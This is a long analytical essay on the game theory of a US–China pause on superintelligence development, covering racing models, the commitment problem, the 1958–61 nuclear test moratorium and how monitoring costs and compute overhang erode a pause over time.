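Players chose the unsafe move about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. They chose it more often when their opponent had just done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. Their willingness to gamble in a separate test did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han found the effects of the opponent's move and of falling behind only in exploratory analyses, after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses, so these findings need to be replicated. The game also had no shared catastrophe, and players risked only their own winnings. That gave them good reason to pay attention to the risk, yet they reacted more to their opponent.

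### The original model

Most of these models descend from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. Even at the highest enmity, *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win no worse than a disaster. No team can decide not to build.

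The model's best-known result is that information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and μ is 2, so capability can count for twice as much as safety. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, and if each knows both, it is 42%. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows nothing can't tell whether a risk would make any difference.

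Enmity and extra teams usually raise the risk too. Halving the enmity cuts the risk from 42% to 23%. With five ignorant teams instead of two, the risk rises from zero to 60%.

The result about information may be less of a problem for inspections during a pause than it seems, because inspectors can report that a rival has stopped without reporting how close to superintelligence it was. Nobody in the model can stop, so it can't be used to judge the value of reporting that a rival has stopped. Reporting how close the rival was could be harmful, for the reason Armstrong and his co-authors give, and Tan's prediction of a late sprint fits their result.

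A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh suggests the opposite. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, they study two firms that share the risk of a disaster and find that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. They also find that a perpetual race is possible when the risk is low but not when it is high. A treaty would probably work best if inspectors checked compliance thoroughly but revealed little about capabilities.

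### The model of Roussel and colleagues

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, keep the basic structure of the 2013 model but allow catastrophe to be worse than defeat. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. Four variables describe their situation:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth.
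- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both countries and is measured against a safe win worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

Roussel and his co-authors assume that a country that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a country that wins after pausing has none. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. In surveys covering more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction, and an earlier survey's estimate for a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. No survey produced the 15% itself, which is a judgement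 that lies between these figures.

If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a country that pauses gives a boost of *B* = 0.15/σ. Let *Q* be a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The appendix gives two thresholds for each country, which with a 15% risk come to the following:

- Breaking a rival's pause pays if *C* < (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))*Q* − 1.
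- Answering a race by racing pays if *C* < (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*B* − 1)*Q* − 1.

Both thresholds rise with *Q*, and the laggard has less chance of winning without the boost, so it is always more tempted than the leader.

The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, they either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner is afraid enough to pause even though the laggard is racing, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these ranges of *C*:

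| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 1.4 (none) | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Two evenly matched countries have by far the widest trust range, so they have the most to gain from reassurance. Reassurance doesn't help when one country is far ahead, because the frontrunner's restraint gives the laggard its opening.

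A smaller prize makes a pause easier to keep, and so does a race that depends more on luck. For evenly matched countries, lowering the prize *W* from 1 to 0.7 halves the threshold for breaking a pause, from 1.6 to 0.8, and lowers the threshold for answering a race from 8.9 to 5.9. Doubling σ, which measures how much luck decides the race, from 0.1 to 0.2 instead lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2. Cutting corners helps less when σ is higher: a country that breaks its rival's pause raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% at σ = 0.1, but only to 68% at σ = 0.2. Roussel and his co-authors describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in the formulas one of the two countries always builds it.

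"Pause" in this model also means something closer to slow, careful development than to a halt, because when both countries pause, one of them still wins by building superintelligence safely. Under a halt like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, nobody builds superintelligence while the agreement lasts, so the model's exact thresholds may not apply. The trust range is wide partly because a second racer adds so little danger. Between evenly matched countries, the chance of catastrophe is 12% if one races and 15% if both do. Roussel and his co-authors acknowledge that a losing country might later build its own superintelligence, which would add to the danger. They also list other simplifications, including that each country decides only once and that domestic politics plays no part.

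They believe that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that worry about AI has spread, but not how a president would weigh catastrophe against defeat. Some of it is also out of date, because Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI safety that they mention. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language version of the argument from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to bring more benefit than harm. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

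### When the parties disagree about the danger

The models above mostly assume that both sides see the same risk. If *C* is 10 in the worked example, a government expects to gain from breaking a pause when it puts the risk from a lone racer below about 9%, and informed people's estimates fall on both sides of that figure. According to the LessWrong essay, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have both given probabilities of AI takeover of 10% or more, while the median forecast of extinction is about 5%.

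If any one party can end the pause, the party most optimistic about ending it decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this causes problems even among people who all want the common good. Suppose a harmful action has a true value of −1, and each person's estimate of that value is unbiased but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly think the action worthwhile 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

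One of their examples is the nuclear physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and lead to an extremely powerful bomb, and he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on such a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Someone who breaks a pause might also overestimate the threat from a rival and find out only afterwards.

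Sharing evidence could bring estimates closer together, but Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that this will be enough, because people often still disagree after seeing the same facts, and some facts are too dangerous to share. Parties could also discount their own optimism. A government that is alone in thinking superintelligence safe could treat everyone else's restraint as evidence that it is wrong. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. But it is hard to imagine a president reasoning this way, since a rival might be holding back only because it lacks the chips.

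A common rule requires less of the parties, because they can keep their opinions as long as they don't act on them alone. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because the moratorium lasted less than a year and the scientists were not trying to stop each other from dominating the world.

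A treaty that allows development to resume only by joint decision is a rule of this kind. It has the opposite weakness, because the most pessimistic party can prolong the pause after the danger has passed. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China a veto each, so if one government were optimistic and the other kept blocking it, the optimistic one would have a growing reason to leave.

Agreement about the danger may not be enough either, because each side also has to know that the other agrees. Abraham and colleagues stress the need for common knowledge of the risks. If a government in the trust range privately fears catastrophe but believes its rival doesn't, it will expect the rival to race and so will race too.

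### When estimates follow interests

A government or company that wants the prize has a motive to conclude that its own project is safe, so errors about the danger are unlikely to be random. Tan shows how this bias could strengthen the incentive to race. If a country believes that its AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, going first gains it an additional *D*(π_self − π_rival), where *D* is the harm from catastrophe and π is each side's chance of being safe. He calls this gain the "saviour premium". If the country puts its own chance at 90% and its rival's at 80%, and catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, the premium is as large as the prize itself. The premium grows with *D*, so those who fear catastrophe most can have the strongest urge to race.

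Tan cites the heads of three AI companies, Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have each justified building advanced AI partly on the grounds that leaving it to others would be dangerous. At most one of the three can be running the safest company. But a pause that everyone trusted would remove this added incentive to build it.

Outside assessors could also replace the parties' own estimates. Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which third parties estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Both numbers are judgements, and a treaty would need assessors that both Washington and Beijing trusted.

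Even honest estimates would leave a gap, because each party counts only the harm to itself. In the worked example, one country's gain from a safe win is the other's loss, so a breach always leaves the two worse off in total, by 0.3*C*, but the country that commits it can still benefit. Gan's model separates the effect of ignoring others' losses from the effect of competition for the prize. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, while under a common limit they would take 69 months. Averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the extra catastrophe risk if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%.

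### When safety research succeeds

A pause is supposed to give researchers time to make superintelligence safe, but if they succeed, they also remove the fear of losing control that kept the parties from breaking the pause.

In the worked example, a government with *C* = 10 does best to keep to the pause when it begins, whatever its rival does. In Gan's model, safety research continues during a pause, and a year of it multiplies the danger at every later stage by about 0.36. At that rate, the risk from one racer would fall within a year from 15% to about 5.6%, and the risk from two racers from 25% to about 9.8%. Any government with *C* below about 17 would then do better to break the pause if its rival kept to it, and any with *C* below about 23 would do better to race if its rival raced. The government with *C* = 10 would therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma. Breaking the pause would first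 become its better choice after about six months, when the risk from a lone racer fell below 9%.

Gan chose his rate of safety progress to fit the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the timing is not a forecast. If the risk fell by a tenth each year, as in Bostrom's example of when to launch superintelligence, the temptation to break the pause would take almost five years to return. At either rate, it returns well before superintelligence is safe, since a 9% chance of catastrophe is still terrible for everyone else.

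The parties could respond by ending the pause together once they agreed that the danger was low enough. In the worked example they would gain nothing from this, because one side's victory is the other's defeat. In reality, a safe superintelligence that cured diseases could benefit both if the winner shared it. Another reason fear might last, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that solving alignment would remove only one of several catastrophic risks. For instance, a rival might still go to war to stop the project. But a government that had solved alignment might think it could manage that risk.

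The temptation to break the pause is probably greatest if one party makes a safety breakthrough and keeps it secret. Its own risk of losing control falls while its rivals stay afraid and keep to the pause, so it could expect to race alone. Publishing safety research would prevent this, but it would also make every party less afraid at the same time.

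## Why a promise to keep pausing may not be believed

A government that wants a pause today may gain from breaking it in two years, for instance because safety research has made superintelligence look less dangerous. If its rivals foresee this, they have little reason to believe its promise to keep pausing. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can arise even when everyone is honest about their present intentions, because no world government exists to make a superpower keep its promises.

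### How repetition makes promises credible

Countries keep many agreements that nobody can enforce, and the usual explanation is that they will have to deal with each other again. In a prisoner's dilemma that two countries play every year, each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. A country that cheats on a cooperating partner gets 2 and leaves the partner with −1. In a single year, cheating always gives the higher payoff. But suppose each country cooperates until the other cheats, and never again after that. A cheat then gets 2 once and nothing more, while a country that keeps its word gets 1 every year. If it values each year's payoff at a fraction δ of the previous year's, keeping its word is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ), which is at least 2 when δ is 0.5 or more.

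The general result is called the folk theorem. If players are patient enough and the game has no fixed end, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst payoff the others could force on it. Mutual cooperation is one such outcome, but many others are worse, so the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible.

The threat works only if the country that cheats will still need its partner's cooperation afterwards. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Neither can believably promise not to shoot, however long they expect to be neighbours, because a dead man can't retaliate. Similarly, if a country gained a decisive strategic advantage from superintelligence, its partner could no longer retaliate effectively.

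### What suspicion does to a pause

Suppose a pause is worth 1 a year to a government with a discount factor δ of 0.95. A pause that lasts forever is then worth 20 in total. A successful breakout, in which the government builds superintelligence before anyone can stop it, is worth 200, and a failed one is worth 0. The government then does better on average by breaking the pause if the chance of success is more than 20/200, or 10%.

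Now suppose the government thinks that its rival has a 10% chance each year of breaking out successfully and leaving it with nothing. The value of staying, *V*, is this year's 1 plus a 90% chance of being in the same position next year:

*V* = 1 + 0.95 × 0.9 × *V*

This gives a *V* of about 6.9, so breaking the pause pays if the chance of success is more than about 3.4%. The rival need not have done anything. Smaller suspicions also matter:

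| Yearly chance of a successful breakout by the rival | Value of staying | Breaking pays if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 10% |
| 2% | 14.5 | 7.2% |
| 5% | 10.3 | 5.1% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 3.4% |

A pause can survive suspicion, though, if breakouts are unlikely enough to succeed. Suppose both countries have the same chance of success, and a government fears that its rival will try every year until it succeeds. If each attempt has less than about a 5% chance, the government still does better to stay in the pause. If each has more than a 10% chance, it would leave even if it trusted its rival completely. Trust affects the decision only between those figures. Making breakouts harder therefore reduces both each side's temptation to leave and its fear that the other will.

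### The argument that a pause is impossible

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, argues that no rational government could keep a pause, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. According to the essay, a pause would require four conditions, none of which holds: the game continues indefinitely, the parties can verify compliance, pausing is the rational choice, and uncertainty favours caution.

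The folk theorem can apply even when a game is certain to end eventually, so the paper is too strict in requiring some chance that the game goes on forever. A game with a 1% chance of ending each year will certainly end, but players with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 would act as if it were 0.94. The paper's better point, made in a footnote, is that superintelligence would end the game because a player chose to end it and gained by doing so. That makes a pause harder to keep than an ordinary agreement, but a pause can still hold if breakouts are unlikely to succeed.

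One argument about verification contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons. Owning a bomb doesn't win a war, and everyone would know within minutes if a country used one, but a country could cross the threshold to superintelligence in secret. It could do so through a hypothetical "splice program", research that looks exactly like permitted work until it crosses that threshold. Monitors can't tell honest research from dishonest research if both produce the same evidence.

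But whether they produce the same evidence depends on what the pause permits. A splice program would be easier to hide under Plan A, where companies go on training new models, than under MIRI's draft, where large data centres may only run existing ones. A commenter proposed a simpler check, a ban on building giant data centres or very advanced chip factories. The author agreed that this would be much easier to verify than software, but replied that the dangerous threshold is a level of capability, which a breakthrough in methods might reach with less compute.

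The author then argues that pausing would be irrational even if play were indefinite and compliance verifiable. Nobody knows how likely a rival is to cheat or a breakout to succeed, so the author proposes to choose by minimax regret. Regret is the gap between what a choice brings and what the best choice would have brought in the same circumstances, and the rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. With the payoffs used above, and a loss of control that is five times as bad as winning is good, the regrets are as follows:

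| | Breakout would succeed | Breakout would fail | Breakout would end in loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | Gets 20, regret 180 | Gets 20, regret 0 | Gets 20, regret 0 |
| **Break** | Gets 200, regret 0 | Gets 0, regret 20 | Gets −1,000, regret 1,020 |

If the possible outcomes exclude loss of control, the largest regret is 180 for staying and 20 for breaking, so the rule favors breaking the pause. This would be true even if a breakout had a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, because the rule depends only on the worst case. If the outcomes include loss of control, the largest regret from breaking is 1,020, and the rule favors staying. If a rival broke out first, the largest regret from staying would rise only to 200. The argument also assumes that nobody can rule out secret cheating, so it depends on the claim about verification after all.

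The same commenter objected that a defector who loses control of its AI loses too. The author accepted that winning is good for the winner in the model, and that the prize might really be a lottery. This undermines the claim that no degree of danger could make pausing rational. In the worked example, a 15% chance of losing control after a successful breakout would cut the value of the breakout from 200 to 0.85 × 200 − 0.15 × 1,000 = 20. Only a breakout certain to succeed would then match a pause that everyone trusted. As in the one-round game, this fear restrains a government less when it distrusts its rival.

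A harder worry to answer, also raised in the reply, is that the people most willing to break a pause will tend to be those who care least about safety, so a pause could leave the most reckless developers in the lead.

The author argues that a government would have to be almost sure that its rival was not cheating, and that it can never be. This argument relies on the author's earlier essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, which says that today's evidence fits hopeful and gloomy theories of AI equally well, so estimates of the probability of catastrophe mostly reflect people's starting assumptions. A commenter objected that aliens who had never seen a meteor strike could still work out what a Moon-sized one would do to their planet. The author replied that the aliens would agree on the physics, while people disagree about how AI might cause a disaster.

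Even if that is right about extinction, it is a poor argument about cheating. Governments have cheated on many treaties, and others can use their records to estimate how likely they are to cheat. A government also does not need to be almost sure about its rival to keep the pause. In the worked example, a government that gave its own breakout a 5% chance of success would keep the pause as long as it thought its rival's yearly chance of a successful breakout was below 5.3%.

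The paper also predicts that a pause will unravel over time. As progress makes a breakout easier, each government expects the other to attempt one sooner, and so tries sooner itself, until neither is willing to wait.

### Whether fear compounds

The economist Thomas Schelling asked whether mutual fear could build up like this between rational opponents. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) describes a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Striking first out of fear of being struck is called pre-emption.

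In his model, each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A side that attacks alone gets *h*, which is less than 1, and its victim gets −*h*. Each side has a known probability of attacking even when it shouldn't, through madness, error or a hidden preference for war. A rational side waits if the probability that its opponent will attack this way is below 1 − *h*. That threshold is 50% when *h* is 0.5, but only 10% when *h* is 0.9.

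The two sides' fears do not compound. If both probabilities are below the limit, each side can see that the other has no reason to strike first, and the danger stays at its original level. Both sides attack at once if either probability is above the limit. A pause between calculating governments might therefore look completely stable until a small change in the odds ended it.

Schelling also considered players who act from nerves rather than calculation. If each becomes more likely to shoot as he grows more frightened, and each can see the other's fear, the danger does build up. The same could happen to governments whose officials have only hours to interpret an alarming report. The calculating players also know exactly how likely the other is to attack without good reason, which parties to a pause may not know.

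Even if winning is worth more than peace, peace can still hold as long as an attack is unlikely to surprise the other side. In the worked example, winning is worth ten times as much as the pause, so Schelling's condition gives the same limit as before, a 10% chance of success. Schelling concluded that a player can gain by visibly limiting its own ability to surprise the other. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

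Fearon thinks it far-fetched that mutual fear alone would stop two states from cooperating, because they could talk to each other. He is more concerned with cases in which talking doesn't help.

### When power is about to shift

One such case is a large advantage from striking first. Let *p*₁ be a country's chance of winning if it attacks and *p*₂ its chance if the other side attacks. If *p*₁ − *p*₂ is larger than the combined harm war does to the two countries, measured as a share of what they are fighting over, any peaceful division leaves at least one side wanting to attack. Suppose the country wins 70% of the time if it attacks and 40% if the other side does, and war does each side harm equal to 10% of what is at stake. The advantage of 30 points exceeds the combined harm of 20. Both sides would still prefer some settlements to war, but neither could be trusted to keep them.

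Fearon doubts that governments often reason this way. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, they did not think this advantage made war unavoidable. They had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

He considers preventive war, in which a country attacks because it expects to be weaker later, more common. Suppose two countries are in dispute over something worth 1 a year, or 20 in all. The declining country has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but only a 10% chance from next year. Fighting now is worth 10 to it, minus the cost of the war. To prevent the war, its rival could let it have everything for a year, which is worth 1. But the rival can't believably promise to be generous after that, because by then it could take nearly everything.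 The declining country will therefore fight now even if the war costs it almost 9, close to half the total value in dispute.

In Fearon's account, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects to be attacked. A government that expects a rival to reach superintelligence first might break a pause for the same reason, even if it is sure the rival would never start a war.

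Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that large, rapid shifts in power are the common cause of preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over future bargaining power. Superintelligence might produce the largest and fastest such shift in history. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, therefore argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war as one state approaches superintelligence. A working pause prevents the shift, which is a good reason to sign one, but a party that expects to be behind when the pause ends still has to worry about what its rival will demand then.

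Inspections show what a rival is doing now, but they don't solve this problem. In Fearon's argument, the two sides can't trust each other's promises about the future even though they understand each other perfectly. Powell adds that a state may attack because deterring its enemy forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. A government that had to spend decades paying for inspections and keeping its own AI programme ready to restart might come to see a pause in the same way.

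### Changes of leadership

Fearon deliberately assumes that motives never change. But American presidents and Chinese general secretaries are eventually replaced, and they can't control what their successors believe about superintelligence. A 30-year pause would last for more than seven American presidential terms. If seven new presidents each had a 10% chance of being willing to break the pause, there would be a 52% chance that at least one would break it, even without counting changes of leadership in China.

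The risk remains even though a new leader might be more cautious than the last, because a pause lasts only if every leader keeps it, and a cautious successor can't undo a breakout that has already succeeded.

The prospect of a new leader can also weaken a pause in advance, and a president might even break it because a trusted counterpart is about to retire. Suppose a government trusts its rival's current leader completely, but expects him to leave in four years and thinks his successors will have a 10% yearly chance of breaking out successfully. Staying in the pause is then worth about 9.3 today, so the minimum chance of success that makes breaking the pause worthwhile falls immediately from 10% to 4.7%.

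### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The nuclear powers once tried to stop testing without a treaty. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958. People around the world grew afraid of the fallout. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests. That summer, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed. All three countries carried out more tests in September and October, before the negotiations began.

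The promises began to weaken within days. The Soviet Union kept testing after negotiations opened. Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its offer, but that the country would refrain from testing "for the time being" (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958). The Soviet tests soon stopped. In August 1959, the Soviet Union promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, according to The Press's *Atom Tests* (1959).

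The United States extended its halt to nuclear testing only to the end of 1959. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* records that, by then, data from American underground tests had persuaded officials that the Geneva experts' monitoring system was weaker than they had thought. Burr and Montford write that the new data were misleading, but the dispute over inspections was still damaging. The moratorium also had critics at home. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reports that Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, called for new tests because he thought the country could not risk falling behind.

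In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower declared the United States "free to resume" nuclear testing. He promised only to announce any resumption in advance, and said laboratory work on weapons would continue. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union had pledged not to resume testing unless "the Western Powers" did, and it was debatable whether the French test released it from that pledge.

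The halt lasted another 20 months after the American promise expired. In spring 1960 the negotiators came close to a partial ban, but they lost the chance in May, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The military on both sides wanted to test. By the summer of 1961, President Kennedy was studying whether to resume, according to an official test history in the archive of the human rights group ICAAD.

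The Soviet Union was the first to resume testing, announcing its decision on 30 August and starting on 1 September. A week later, American intelligence analysts judged in the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) that Moscow had probably decided in late July, after preparing its test sites for many months. They thought the main technical reason was work on missile defences and the main political reason was a wish to intimidate the West over Berlin. They also thought that in the spring Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume soon and take the blame. Suspicion was thus probably one motive for the preparations, though not for the final decision, because by July or August it was clear that Washington had not decided to resume soon.

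The United States was much less ready. The White House did not ask for a standby testing plan until 8 August, according to the document list in the State Department's *August 1961*. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September. Officials then arranged an immediate purchase of cables, according to a chronology held by ICAAD. The first American test took place on 15 September. The Soviet Union had carried out eleven tests by the time of the second American one, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Unless an agreement also forbids preparations, a country can use them to gain a head start while still complying.

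The case is also a reason for caution about applying the folk theorem. Either side could answer new nuclear tests with its own within weeks, so the threat of retaliation was real, but the moratorium still collapsed. The case gives less support to the claim that new leaders are the main danger, because Khrushchev had been in power throughout, although the American presidency had changed hands in January 1961.

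An AI pause would be harder to keep than the moratorium in some ways. According to the intelligence estimate, new Soviet tests were very unlikely to produce usable weapons within a few months, but a breakout to superintelligence might be decisive in that time. A training run might also be easier to hide than a large explosion in the atmosphere. On the other hand, the moratorium was weaker than an AI pause is meant to be. It consisted of separate statements, each with its own conditions, and no inspectors entered either country. A bomb also couldn't take over the country that built it, so neither government had that reason to hold back from testing.

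The two sides were also able to try again. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left underground tests legal because they could not agree on how to inspect for them.

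## How the temptation changes while a pause lasts

The Soviet Union could resume nuclear testing two days after announcing it would in 1961 because it had spent months preparing while still observing the testing moratorium. A party to an AI pause could become more able to break it without preparing, if it kept buying chips to serve its customers and so had more computing power each year that it could turn to forbidden research.

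### Breakout time, response window and overhang

Suppose a country secretly restarts forbidden development and needs 12 months to reach a capability that its rivals can't counter. Those 12 months are its breakout time. If the rivals need two months to restart their own programmes, their inspectors have ten months to find the breach in time. Those ten months are the response window.

An overhang is a stock of chips or methods that builds up during a pause and would speed up a breakout. A country that starts with one million AI chips and doubles its stock every six months has four million after a year. The agreement may let it use the extra three million only to run existing models, but it could switch them to training on the day it broke the pause. Methods build up too if researchers keep publishing ideas that no one is allowed to use during the pause.

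An overhang shrinks the response window by a larger proportion than it shrinks the breakout time. If the breakout time in the example fell by half, from 12 months to six, the window would fall by 60%, from ten months to four, because the rivals would still need two months to restart.

### Gan's model

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how fast the window shrinks and when the pause stops being worth its cost. His model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Capability, *F*, runs from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's rate of progress is

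d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε

Here *K* is the leader's compute, *x* is the share of that compute used for capability research, and φ(*F*) is how productive research is with help from AI at level *F*. Gan assumes that φ rises tenfold as *F* goes from 0 to 1. He sets ε at 0.5, so four times the compute only doubles the speed of research. Compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every year.

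The follower, whose capability is *F*_B, has two sources of progress:

d*F*_B/d*t* = *a*e^(γ*t*) × φ(*F*_B)/φ(0) + δ(*F* − *F*_B)

The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at speed *a* and grows with its compute at rate γ. The second is diffusion, the knowledge that spreads from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first provides 81% of the follower's progress. It fades as the gap narrows, and the follower must close the rest of the gap through its own slow research. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

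If both countries keep the pause, the gap between them doesn't change. But a follower that starts cheating later has more chips, so it closes that gap sooner. After two years of full compliance, catching up takes 5.74 months instead of 12. A rule that inspectors must find any breach within ten months would therefore be good enough on the first day, but ten months would be too long a year later, when the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up.

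Gan then asks whether inspections can deter cheating without burdening either country more than it would accept. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. If one cheats and isn't caught in time, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.

Let *m* be the rate at which inspectors find an ongoing breach, in findings per month, and *w* the response window in months. A cheat escapes with probability e^(−*mw*), so keeping the pause is at least as good as cheating if

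2.5 ≥ 1 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) + 3.2 × e^(−*mw*)

This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than 1.5, its gain from pausing instead of racing, so *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. In the main example the rival can restart immediately, so the window equals the catch-up time:

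| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspections could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

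In this model, monitoring can deter cheating even when cheating would probably succeed. At the required level of monitoring, inspectors catch only 32% of breaches in time, which is enough because a cheat loses 1.5 if caught and gains only 0.7 if not. Catching 90% of breaches would cost a government about 5.2 even at the start, more than three times what it gains from the pause. Real governments would probably want better odds than 32%, so they might give up on the pause sooner than Gan's date.

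The pause would also end before it had removed most of the risk. In Gan's simulation, racing leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. A joint pause with safety research lowers this to 27% if it lasts 12 months, 7% if it lasts 24 and 2.3% if it lasts 36. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If the other country's project continues anyway, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79%.

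### What moves the date

Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the pause supportable until month 31.8 instead of month 18.9. The model's pause is due to end at month 36, so anyone who started cheating after month 31.8 would not have time to catch up before it ended. That time limit would not exist in an open-ended pause. Doubling the cost makes the pause unsupportable from the first day. With the original monitoring cost, the pause stops being supportable at month 14.8 if a country needs one month to restart after a finding, and at month 10.9 if it needs two months or if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

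Gan also considers an agreement that commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader does. In his simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by 32%, from 2.3% to 1.6%. He applies the same percentage cut to the 10% risk he assigns to cooperation in the game, which raises the value of the pause to 2.6 and keeps the pause supportable until month 25.5.

This result depends on the extra safety making only the pause safer. Knowledge of how to control AI would presumably also help a party that cheats. If the 32% cut applied equally to the risks of cheating and racing, the window would have to be at least 12.6 months, but it is only 12 months on the first day. Shared safety research would then make the pause unsupportable from the start, because it would reduce the fear that held the parties back.

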